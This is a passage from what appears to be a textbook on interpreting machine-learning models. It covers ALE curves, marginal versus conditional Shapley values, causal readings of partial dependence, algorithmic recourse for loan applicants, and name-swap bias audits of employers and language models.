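Apley proposed a way to separate the features while staying close to real rows. A journal published the work in 2020, with Jingyu Zhu as co-author. The idea is to measure many small changes, each on rows that are already nearby, and add them up. The resulting curve shows the accumulated local effects, or ALE, of a feature:

1. Divide the feature's range into K intervals with edges z₀, z₁, …, z_K, so that each contains about the same number of rows.
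2. For every row in interval k, run the model with the feature set to the upper edge and again with it set to the lower edge, keeping the other features fixed, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the first interval to the one that contains x.
5. Shift the whole curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

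If n_k is the number of rows in interval k, k(x) is the interval that contains x, and rᵢ again stands for the other features of row i, then

ALE(x) = Σ_{k=1}^{k(x)} (1/n_k) × Σ_{i in interval k} [f(z_k, rᵢ) − f(z_{k−1}, rᵢ)] − constant

For a smooth model and very narrow intervals, this amounts to averaging the slope of f over the rows at each value and then integrating.

Each difference is a small ceteris paribus comparison, and the subtraction removes the influence of the other features. In the model x₁ + x₂², for example, the term x₂² appears in both predictions and cancels, leaving z_k − z_{k−1}. The matching-row curve has no such subtraction, so it includes the average of x₂² among rows with the given x₁.

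Apley tested this with 200 rows scattered closely around the line x₁ = x₂, using x₁ + x₂² as the true outcome. For a regression tree fitted to these rows, ALE came close to the true effects of both features. Partial dependence was badly off because the tree extrapolated into corners with no data, as Hooker and colleagues' forests did. The matching-row curves for x₁ and x₂ looked almost the same, since each mixed the two effects. In a second test, Apley added noise to the outcome and fitted neural networks to 50 fresh datasets. ALE was close to the truth every time, but partial dependence was often too inaccurate to be useful.

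ALE also takes less computation than partial dependence. It needs two predictions per row, regardless of the number of intervals, while partial dependence needs one per row for every grid value. For the 30,162 people in Apley's census data and a grid of 50 values, that is about 60,000 predictions instead of 1.5 million.

### Three curves for the same model

The differences are easy to compute for the last of those four models, x₁ + x₂ + 5(x₁ − x₂)², with both features again equal and spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a value z of x₁, its partial dependence, given earlier for three values, is

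PD(z) = z + 0.5 + 5 × [(z − 0.5)² + 1/12]

For matching rows, x₂ equals z, so the squared term vanishes and M(z) = 2z.

An example for ALE is the interval from 0.2 to 0.3. In a row where both features are 0.22, moving x₁ from the lower edge to the upper edge raises the prediction from 0.422 to 0.552, a difference of 0.13. In a row where both are 0.28, the same move raises it from 0.512 to 0.582, a difference of 0.07. The average difference is 0.1, which equals the width of the interval, so the curve has slope 1 there. The same happens in every interval if the rows are evenly spread. With few rows, the slope would only be close to 1.

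| x₁ | Partial dependence | Matching rows | ALE, starting from 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3.17 | 2 | 1 |

Unrealistic rows bend the partial dependence curve, which first falls and then rises steeply. The matching-row curve has slope 2 because it includes the effect of x₂. ALE attributes half of the total increase to x₁, which seems reasonable because x₁ and x₂ play the same role in the formula.

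But models that agree on all the data can still have different ALE curves. Here x₁ = x₂ in every row, so any model ax₁ + (2 − a)x₂ predicts 2x₁, but its ALE curve for x₁ has slope a, which can be any number, including a negative one. Narrower intervals don't help, because even the smallest step in x₁ alone leaves the line x₁ = x₂. Apley's simulation avoided this problem because its rows were scattered around the line, which gave the fitting method some evidence about each feature separately.

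ALE also doesn't show how the model's prediction for a particular row would change if its x₁ rose from 0.2 to 1. The difference between the ALE curve's heights at those two values is a sum of steps taken on different rows.

With strong interactions, it isn't clear what a single curve for a feature should look like. Apley considers the model x₁x₂, with both features normally distributed around 0 with variance 1 and correlation ρ. Partial dependence is flat. The model's slope in x₁ is x₂, which averages ρz among rows with x₁ = z. ALE integrates this average, so it is the parabola ρ(z² − 1)/2. (Apley prints ρ(z² − 1), but integrating ρz gives the factor of 1/2.) Apley calls the debate over which curve is better largely academic, because neither should be read without the interaction.

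*RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) points out two further weaknesses of ALE. Opposite effects cancel, as they do in partial dependence, so the ALE curve for X₂ in the formula of Goldstein and colleagues is flat too. The result also depends on the interval widths, because narrow intervals contain too few rows for a stable average and wide ones hide changes in slope. *RHALE* therefore chooses intervals of varying width automatically and draws a band around the curve to show how much the individual slopes differ.

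Their method uses the model's derivatives, so it can miss jumps. In the same formula, moving X₃ past 0 changes the outcome by 10X₂, but they conclude that X₃ is unrelated to the outcome because the slope with respect to X₃ is zero. Apley's differences between interval edges would detect that jump, and they also work for decision trees, whose slope is zero almost everywhere.

Gkolemis and colleagues call ALE the only reliable choice when features are highly correlated. The simulations support preferring ALE to partial dependence in such cases, but its advantage may be smaller in practice, since Selbæk and Hammer couldn't distinguish the two methods on their 13 real datasets.

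### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who compute Shapley values have disagreed about whether to use marginal or conditional replacement. They compute these values by revealing a row's features one at a time, recording how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averaging those changes over all possible orders. Marginal and conditional replacement are two ways to fill in the features that are still hidden at each step.

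Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue for conditional replacement. The common method at the time drew hidden features without regard to the known ones, which they say can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. They estimate the conditional distributions and report more accurate approximations of the true Shapley values. But they define the true values through conditional expectations, so the greater accuracy doesn't show that their definition is right.

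Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take the opposite view. In their example, two features are both 0 half of the time and both 1 the other half. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂. For the row where both features are 1, the expected prediction is 0.5 before either feature is fixed at its value and 1 after both are.

With conditional replacement, revealing x₂ first raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1, because x₁ must then be 1 too. If x₁ is revealed first, revealing x₂ adds nothing. x₂ gets the average of these two changes, 0.25, and x₁ also gets 0.25. With marginal replacement, revealing x₂ never changes the expected prediction, so x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets the full 0.5.

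Janzing and colleagues consider it an error to credit a feature that the model doesn't use. They distinguish the properties of a real object from the numbers someone enters into the model. Changing one of those numbers leaves the others as they were, even if the real properties are connected. They argue that the hidden inputs should therefore keep their usual joint distribution and not be conditioned on the known ones. On this view, better estimates of the conditional distribution only bring the method closer to the wrong result.

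A defender of conditional replacement can answer that x₂ is informative even though the model doesn't use it, because anyone who knows x₂ in this example knows the prediction. The model f = x₂ would make the same predictions for every real row, but marginal replacement would give all the credit to x₂ instead. Conditional replacement gives both models the same explanation. It also avoids running the model on the impossible rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), although that requires a good estimate of which rows are possible.

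Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. Marginal replacement is "true to the model" because it credits only features that the model uses, while conditional replacement is "true to the data" because it divides credit among features that carry the same information. For the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with features that average 0 and a row where all three are 1, the marginal values are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ are normally distributed with equal variances and correlation ρ, revealing x₂ first adds 2 + 3ρ to the expected prediction, and revealing it after x₃ adds 2 − 2ρ. The conditional value of x₂ is the average of these two amounts, 2 + ρ/2, and that of x₃ is 3 − ρ/2. At a correlation of 0.8, the values are 2.4 and 2.6.

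Both methods give the pair a total of 5, just as they give the two features in Janzing and colleagues' example a total of 0.5. Aas and colleagues suggest combining the values of dependent features into one value per group, which avoids the disagreement between the methods in both cases.

Giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use can be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body-mass index was not an input, but its correlation with the inputs gave it a conditional value. An auditor could use this to find out whether a model indirectly relies on a sensitive feature that its developers left out. Chen and colleagues note that checking the correlations can also reveal inputs that stand in for such a feature.

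Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of Shapley value in two settings. In the first, a logistic regression predicted whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each kind of value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model the marginal value of a feature is exactly how much the prediction falls when the feature is set to its mean. The test confirms that marginal values describe the model's response, but it doesn't show whether the changes would make the applicant a safer borrower.

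In the second setting, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because a relevant gene that the lasso had skipped could still get credit through genes correlated with it. This helps a biologist choose genes for further experiments, but the ranking alone can't show which genes in a correlated group affect the response.

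Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, worked about as well as computing conditional values. The elastic net's marginal values also recovered more of the relevant genes than the lasso's did. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while computing the conditional values took six hours.

So marginal replacement shows what a model does when an input changes, while conditional replacement shows what knowing a feature tells us about the prediction, given how features go together in the data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between them a source of controversy. Part of the disagreement arises because people use the word "importance" for both.

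With Gaussian perturbation, Clarke and colleagues combine elements of the two positions. They measure how the model itself responds, but at spectra closer to real ones. Chen and colleagues suggest another solution, which is to rewrite the model in terms of underlying factors that vary independently, so that marginal and conditional values are the same. Clarke and colleagues also considered using a less correlated version of the spectrum, but decided against it because the explanation would be hard to relate to the wavelengths the telescope observed.

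## Pneumonia risk and a refused loan: from the model's response to real effects

A doctor usually needs to know what would happen to a patient if their condition or treatment really changed, and neither marginal nor conditional replacement shows this. A model of pneumonia deaths shows how much the real effect can differ from the model's response to a changed entry.

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and is safer for people who don't need a hospital. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe why the project decided against its most accurate models, neural networks. A less accurate program that learned readable rules had found that pneumonia patients with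 a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned this pattern. They knew how to correct it, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. If pregnant women also got more aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk of death. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a single coefficient that a person could find and change.

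### What the asthma term describes

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which describes 14,199 patients by 46 features from their medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray. Just under 11% of the patients died. The new model was additive apart from ten interactions:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + ten terms for pairs of features

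The model ranked the patients by risk slightly better than the alternatives. It scored 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The asthma term again lowered the risk. Unless asthma also appears in one of the ten pairs, switching it from "no" to "yes" lowers the predicted log-odds by the same amount for every patient. This ceteris paribus result is correct for the model and agrees with what happened to the patients in the records. But none of the 46 features is a treatment, so the prediction holds only for patients who get the care that similar patients got in the past.

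Invented figures for 10,000 patients show why that matters:

| | Intensive care | Ordinary care | All patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma | 900 patients, 5% died | 100 patients, 25% died | 7.0% died |
| No asthma | 900 patients, 4% died | 8,100 patients, 12% died | 11.2% died |

A model trained on these records without a column for care predicts a 7% risk of death with asthma and 11.2% without it. Asthma appears to lower the risk by 4.2 percentage points, although the asthma patients died more often under either kind of care. If the hospital trusted the low prediction and gave all 1,000 asthma patients ordinary care, 250 of them would die instead of 70, assuming they responded like the 100 who already got it. Testing the model on more of the old records wouldn't reveal the danger, because most asthma patients in those records received intensive care.

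*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* states that asthma patients have a lower risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively. Whether the model needs correcting therefore depends on its use. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the model suits a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to guide treatment. The model predicts how many patients will die under the usual care, which is what an insurer wants to know.

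Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it removes the reversed sign but may still leave the predicted risk too low. In the invented example, the model would then predict about 11% for asthma patients, well below the 25% who die under ordinary care. Redrawing the term requires an estimate of the death rate under ordinary care, and records in which nearly all asthma patients got intensive care contain little evidence about it.

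Removing the asthma column and retraining has a different weakness, because the new model could pick up part of the same pattern from related features such as wheezing. Caruana and colleagues note that adding or removing features would change some of the remaining curves because the features are correlated.

The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, and would correct both terms if further investigation confirmed this. The researchers on the 1990s project had missed both patterns.

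### Mediators and confounders

Intensive care is a mediator between asthma and survival. Doctors admitted patients to it partly because they had asthma, and it affects whether they live. People with asthma also often seek medical help sooner, a second mediator that Caruana (2017) mentions.

A confounder influences both the feature and the outcome. The pneumonia data probably contain one that involves a blood test for urea nitrogen, which can reveal kidney damage. The model predicts a lower risk for patients who didn't have the test. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors typically didn't order it for patients who seemed healthy. If so, the patient's apparent health influenced the decision to test and was also related to the chance of survival. Cancelling the test for a very sick patient would lower the predicted risk without making the patient safer.

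A variable's role depends on the question. Asthma is a confounder when we ask how intensive care affects survival, because it influences both who gets intensive care and who dies. In the invented records, 4.5% of patients in intensive care died, compared with 12.2% of those in ordinary care. This 7.7-point difference understates the benefit of intensive care, because half of the patients in intensive care had asthma, compared with only about 1% of those in ordinary care.

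To correct for this, we compare patients with the same asthma status and then average the results over everyone in the records, 10% of whom have asthma:

- With intensive care for everyone: 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.1%
- With ordinary care for everyone: 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 12% = 13.3%

The benefit of intensive care is now 9.2 points, which is its real effect if nothing else influences both care and survival. But hospitals tend to put their sickest patients in intensive care, so a real study would also have to adjust for how ill the patients were.

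### When partial dependence has a causal meaning

The two averages above are also the partial dependence on care. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that partial dependence and this kind of causal adjustment share a formula. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had published it in 1993, eight years before Friedman introduced partial dependence:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_c E[Y | X = x, C = c] × P(C = c)

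The left side is the average outcome if someone set X to x for the whole population. C stands for the variables to adjust for. A predictive model f(x, c) estimates E[Y | X = x, C = c], and averaging it over the rows of the data gives the right side. The matching-row curve instead weights the same terms by P(C = c | X = x), which again gives the uncorrected 4.5% and 12.2% for the invented patients.

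Pearl's formula gives the causal effect if C satisfies the back-door criterion. To check it, draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The criterion has two parts:

1. C contains no consequence of X.
2. C blocks every back-door path, meaning every chain of arrows between X and Y, in whatever direction the arrows point, that begins with an arrow into X.

For example, the path "care ← asthma → death" is a back-door path, and including asthma in C blocks it. In general, including a variable in C blocks a path that runs through it, unless both neighbouring arrows on the path point into that variable. In that case the variable is a collider, which blocks the path when it is left out of C. Including a collider or one of its consequences can open the path.

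Partial dependence adjusts for every feature in the model except the one under study, so those other features, as a set, have to satisfy the criterion. Zhao and Hastie call this a fairly strong requirement. Someone who knows the subject has to judge whether it holds, because a dataset doesn't show which features cause others or which causes it leaves out.

They also require the model to predict well, so that it comes close to the process behind the data. Partial dependence averages over unrealistic rows too, so a causal reading also depends on correct predictions for those rows.

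Zhao and Hastie apply the method to air pollution and house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assume that pollution causes none of the other features, such as crime, the age of the houses and the distance to the city centre, and that these features block all back-door paths. Under those assumptions, the partial dependence plots of three models suggest that pollution hardly affects prices until nitrogen oxides reach about 0.67 parts per 10 million, at which point prices drop.

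Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or due to a remaining confounder. The first assumption is also debatable. If polluted air drives wealthier residents away, then the share of poorer residents, another feature in the model, is partly a consequence of pollution. The plot would then leave out the part of pollution's effect that runs through this share. Zhao and Hastie recommend using such plots to suggest causal hypotheses, which a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study should test.

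### Holding a consequence fixed

Suppose the hospital in the invented example adds a column for care to its model. In the data as a whole, 18% of patients had intensive care. The partial dependence on asthma is then

- with asthma: 0.18 × 5% + 0.82 × 25% = 21.4%
- without asthma: 0.18 × 4% + 0.82 × 12% = 10.6%

For the same patients, asthma now appears to *raise* the risk by 10.8 points, whereas without the column it appeared to lower it by 4.2. The new figure applies to a hospital that gives intensive care to 18% of its patients by lottery, regardless of asthma.

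If nothing confounds it, the reduction of 4.2 points is the total effect of asthma under the hospital's old rules, including the benefit of the extra care that asthma patients got. The controlled direct effect, which is the effect of asthma when everyone gets the same care, is an increase of 1 point in intensive care and 13 points in ordinary care. For an admission decision, the hospital should compare the 5% and the 25%, because it is choosing the patient's care, not whether the patient has asthma.

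The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues has no feature for the care patients received, but it includes wheezing, breathing rate and blood oxygen, all of which asthma can affect. Its asthma term compares patients with and without asthma who match on these features, so it doesn't measure asthma's total effect either.

In real data, too, the two kinds of effect can have opposite signs. Zhao and Hastie find that Boston houses far from the main employment centres cost more than houses close to them. They read this as the total effect of distance, since the other features are unlikely to cause a district's location. But in a random forest that also uses crime and the other features, the predicted price falls as distance increases, mostly within the first few units. They interpret this to mean that buyers will pay more to live centrally if the districts are otherwise the same, but that inner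 districts have disadvantages, perhaps crime, that outweigh this.

Their data on cars from 1970 to 1982 give a milder example. Japanese cars went further on a gallon than American ones, but American engines were on average more than twice as large. With engine size and other features held fixed, the forest predicts only a slight advantage for Japanese cars. The larger difference, with nothing held fixed, is the relevant one for a buyer choosing between typical cars from the two countries. The smaller one is closer to a comparison of the manufacturers' technology.

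### One regression, several causal questions

*The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) describes how medical researchers mix up these effects. The first table of a medical article usually describes the participants, and the second often lists the adjusted effect of every variable in a regression. Readers tend to interpret all the numbers in the second table the same way.

In their example, a study asks whether infection with HIV raises the risk of a stroke within ten years. It fits the model

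log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

Westreich and Greenland assume that age influences smoking, that both influence the chance of HIV infection, and that all three influence stroke. The coefficients then have different meanings:

| Coefficient | What the model holds fixed | Effect it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HIV | Smoking and age, which come before HIV | Total effect of HIV |
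| Smoking | Age, and also HIV, which smoking influences | Effect of smoking except through HIV |
| Age | Smoking and HIV, both of which age influences | Effect of ageing except through smoking and HIV |

Suppose HIV adds 2 points to a simple risk score, smoking adds 1 point directly, and smoking also raises the chance of HIV by 10 percentage points. Smoking then raises the average score by 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2 points, but its coefficient in the regression is 1. The researchers would need to fit a second model without HIV to get the total effect of smoking, and a third without HIV or smoking to get the total effect of age.

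Some coefficients can also be more reliable than others. Suppose an unmeasured factor, such as stress, influences only smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient is still right, because stress is connected to HIV only through smoking, which the model includes. But the smoking coefficient is wrong, because smokers are also under more stress.

The age coefficient is wrong too, even though age and stress are unrelated. Both affect smoking, which makes smoking a collider. Among people who smoke equally heavily, those whose age makes heavy smoking unusual are more likely to smoke because of stress, so the regression attributes some of the effect of stress to age. Yet the researchers can't drop smoking from the model, because they need it to estimate the effect of HIV.

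The problem also arises outside linear formulas. An analyst who draws partial dependence plots for all 46 pneumonia features gets 46 similar-looking curves, but each holds a different set of causes and consequences fixed. A causal argument that justifies one curve doesn't justify the others.

Westreich and Greenland also question whether every direct effect corresponds to something anyone could do. Producing the direct effect of ageing, for instance, would require making people keep smoking at the same level as they get older, which would be unethical.

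### Telling an applicant what would have changed the decision

The distinction between a model's response and a real effect also matters to people who want a different decision from a model. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose, for example, telling a refused loan applicant that the bank refused the loan because their income was £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. Their definition holds all other variables constant. A lender can give such an explanation without revealing how its model works.

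To find one, a program looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision. If x is the applicant's row, h the decision and dist a measure of distance between rows, the task is to

minimise dist(x, x′) subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x)

When only one feature may change, the smallest change that would get the loan approved takes the applicant to the nearest point where their ceteris paribus curve crosses the approval threshold. When several may change, the choice of distance measure affects which features change. Wachter and colleagues prefer to divide each feature's absolute change by that feature's typical spread and add up the results, because this tends to leave most features unchanged.

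They want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. An explanation can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. For one law student, their program found that a model would have predicted an average score if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the admission test and had been white. No student can act on that, but it shows that the model's score depends on race, which would be a reason to contest it.

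Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that they treat features as independent. One reason they give is that applicants can use the explanations to look for errors in their data. If a clerk typed the wrong income, correcting it changes nothing else in the row, so ceteris paribus is the right comparison. They also argue that an accurate causal model is difficult to build and even harder to explain to a lay person. These reasons are convincing for checking and contesting a decision but weaker for advice, because someone who changes their income may well change their savings too.

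### The loan calculation when savings respond

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show the difference with an invented lender that approves a loan if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000 dollars

An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 reaches only 200,000. Either the salary would have to rise to 100,000 with savings held fixed, or savings would have to rise to 30,000 with the salary held fixed.

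Now suppose that people save 30% of their salary, so that savings = 0.3 × salary + u, where u covers everything else that affects this person's savings. Karimi and colleagues work out the result of a raise in three steps, following Pearl:

1. Use the current figures to find u, which is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to its new value, for example 85,000.
3. Recalculate the savings with the same u. They are now 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

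With a raise of 10,000, the applicant reaches 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which is enough. Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 to the total directly and another 1.5 through savings. Someone who followed the first advice and waited for a salary of 100,000 would have savings of 32,500 by then and reach 262,500, far more than necessary.

In that case the ceteris paribus advice calls for more change than necessary, but it can also fail altogether. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a team that wants a higher yield from its rice paddy. A model might recommend a higher location with everything else unchanged. But if the temperature drops by one degree for every 100 metres of elevation, the move may not improve the predicted yield.

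They prove that, with rare exceptions, the applicant ends up with exactly the recommended row only if the changed features don't affect the others. In the loan example, savings don't affect the other features, so an applicant who puts the recommended additional 5,000 dollars in the bank gets the loan.

They instead propose searching for the easiest action that reverses the decision once the action's effects on other features are included. This also allows for features, such as a credit score, that a person can't change directly but that change in response to others. An action can replace the existing mechanism behind a feature, as a greenhouse on the new paddy would by setting the temperature regardless of elevation. It can also add to that mechanism, as when an applicant borrows money from relatives and keeps saving 30% of their salary.

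Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on German credit records. For a 32-year-old man whom the model rated as risky, the ordinary method's advice was to wait six years. Their method's advice was to wait one year and ask for 800 dollars less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 to 22 months. Across 50 rejected people, following the ordinary advice took on average 39% more effort when the model was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

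These percentages measure only the size of the advantage under the assumptions of Karimi and colleagues. Their method considers a set of actions that includes the ordinary advice and picks the one requiring the least effort, so it can never do worse by its own measure of effort. That measure divides each change by the feature's range in the data, so a raise of 10,000 dollars counts as about half as much effort as saving 5,000 dollars, which many applicants would dispute. Nobody in the experiment followed the advice. Karimi and colleagues calculated its consequences with linear equations they had fitted to the same kind of records.

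### When the causal structure is uncertain

The main objection is that the method needs the true causal model, which Karimi and colleagues concede is rarely known. They reply that any advice about real actions relies on causal assumptions. Ordinary counterfactual advice assumes that the features don't affect one another, or that applicants can hold them fixed without effort or expense.

The loan example shows how much depends on the assumption. Let savings change by b dollars for each extra dollar of salary. The applicant is 25,000 short, so the raise they need is

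25,000 / (1 + 5b)

| Change in savings per extra dollar of salary | Raise needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 16,667 |
| 0 | 25,000 |
| −0.1 | 50,000 |
| −0.2 or lower | No raise is enough |

An applicant who gets a raise of 10,000 but saves only a tenth of it reaches 215,000, and the lender refuses again. In this case the causal advice is worse than the ceteris paribus advice, which is to get a raise of 25,000 and which works as long as savings don't fall. But savings might well fall, for instance if the better-paid job is in a more expensive city. So holding savings fixed is cautious only if we already know that they won't fall when income rises.

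Partial knowledge can therefore be useful. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge: a probabilistic approach* (2020), by the same three researchers and Julius von Kügelgen, takes up this problem. In the loan example, a probabilistic approach could start from knowing only that b lies between 0.1 and 0.3, with every value equally likely. A raise of 12,500 is enough if b is at least 0.2, so it has a 50% chance of success. For a 95% chance, the raise has to be enough at b = 0.11, which takes about 16,100. The lender could give the applicant both figures.

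Another option is to learn part of the causal structure from data. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) does this to explain predictions rather than to give advice, using a kind of causal diagram that allows for unmeasured confounders. Such methods require fewer assumptions, but data alone often aren't enough to determine which way an arrow in the diagram points.

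More recent research also considers what a particular person can change. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) revisits how to personalise such advice, and *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) studies predictions that people can't change. Under the invented lender's rule, a pensioner with a fixed income of 40,000 dollars who can't save more than 35,000 would receive such a prediction, because the most they can reach is 215,000. An explanation that recommends savings of 37,000 would be correct about the model but useless to them.

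Even advice that gets the loan approved may not make the applicant more likely to repay it. Borrowing 5,000 dollars from relatives raises the bank balance to 30,000 and reverses the decision, but it also leaves the applicant with another debt. To predict whether the applicant would then repay the loan, the lender would need to know what causes people to repay, but its records may show only that people with larger balances usually do.

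## Résumés that differ only in the name: testing employers and language models

The invented lender approved loans by a known formula, so we could calculate what would have changed its decision. Nobody has such a formula for an employer who reads job applications. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious applications under Black- and White-sounding names and counted the replies.

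They started from real résumés on two job websites, removed the names and contact details, and sorted the résumés into a higher-quality and a lower-quality group. For the names, they searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for first names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other. Most advertisements got four résumés, two of each quality. Within each quality group, chance decided which résumé went out under a name such as Lakisha Washington and which under one such as Emily Walsh. Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 advertisements with 4,870 résumés. The table shows how often employers called or wrote back to offer an interview:

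| | White-sounding names | Black-sounding names | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All résumés | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.20 |
| Lower quality | 8.50% | 6.19% | 2.31 |
| Higher quality | 10.79% | 6.70% | 4.09 |

The overall gap is about four times its standard error, a measure of how much such a figure varies by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain it. An extra year of work experience raised the callback rate by 0.4 percentage points, so a White-sounding name had about the same effect as eight more years of experience.

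Bertrand and Mullainathan also conclude, on weaker evidence, that good credentials help Black applicants less. The gap is 1.78 points larger for the better résumés, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.6 points if we treat the replies as independent. When they sort résumés by the callback rate predicted from their contents, the difference is 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.

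### Random assignment in place of an exact copy

An ideal ceteris paribus test would send an employer the same résumé twice, once with a White-sounding name and once with a Black-sounding name, but the employer would notice the duplicate. Let Y(W) be 1 if the employer would call back the application with the White-sounding name and 0 if not, and let Y(B) be the same for the Black-sounding name. The effect of the name on that application is Y(W) − Y(B), but the researchers can observe only one of the two terms.

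They can still estimate the average effect, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages:

E[Y(W) − Y(B)] = E[Y(W)] − E[Y(B)]

White-sounding names are assigned at random, so the applications that get them are a random sample of all the applications, and their callback rate estimates E[Y(W)]. The callback rate for applications with Black-sounding names estimates E[Y(B)] in the same way. No two résumés have to match, because in large groups the remaining differences roughly even out, including unrecorded ones. In this experiment, 72% of the résumés in each group listed a college degree, and the average work experience was 7.86 years in one group and 7.83 in the other.

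Earlier researchers had sent pairs of Black and White actors to job interviews. They matched the actors on height, age, dress and manner, but two people always differ in other ways, and the actors knew what the study was about. Sending employers résumés that differ only in the name avoids both problems.

But random assignment lets us estimate only the average effect, not how a particular employer treats applicants. Of the employers in the experiment, 8.4% favoured the White-sounding names and 3.5% the Black-sounding ones. The rest treated both groups equally, mostly by calling nobody. An unprejudiced employer who liked just one of the four résumés would count as favouring one group, so we can't infer from these percentages how many employers discriminated.

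### The same test on a language model

A language model can read the same application twice without noticing, as long as each reading starts a new conversation. An auditor can therefore make the exact comparison that was impossible with employers:

1. Write a prompt that contains the instructions, the job, the résumé and a gap for the name.
2. Fill the gap with names from each group and leave everything else unchanged.
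3. Record the answer, which may be yes or no, a rating, a salary or a ranking.
4. Repeat this for many résumés, jobs and names, and average the differences.

A language model can answer "yes" to a prompt once and "no" the next time, because it assigns a probability to each possible next word and programs usually pick one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose changing the name lowers the probability of "yes" from 60% to 55%. With 100 answers per name, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the auditor would probably miss the effect. With 1,500 answers per name, the standard error is about 1.8 points.

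Many auditors instead set the "temperature" to 0, which makes the program pick the most likely word. They then don't have to repeat each prompt, but they see only which answer is most likely, not how likely it is. If the probability of "yes" drops from 60% to 55%, the answer stays the same, but if it drops from 52% to 48%, the answer changes to "no". Gao and Kreiss (2025) found in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* that measures based on the chosen answer tended to show more gender bias than measures based on the probabilities.

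### Audits with different results

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to advance applicants to a phone interview. They used 6,006 real job postings with four pairs of invented applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all, and kept the prompt fixed and the temperature at 0. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, advanced applicants with White-sounding names more often, by 2.12 points. For comparison, the paper cites a gap of 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) measured among human recruiters at 108 large American companies.

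None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of these results were no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Most of the newer models also favoured women, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men.

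The average gap can be small even when many decisions change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 953 pairs got a yes only for the White-sounding name and 443 only for the Black-sounding one, so the gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, changing the name changed the answer in 15% of pairs, but most of these changes cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.01 points. To find out how many of the changes were due to race, one would also have to swap one White-sounding name for another, since that may change some answers too.

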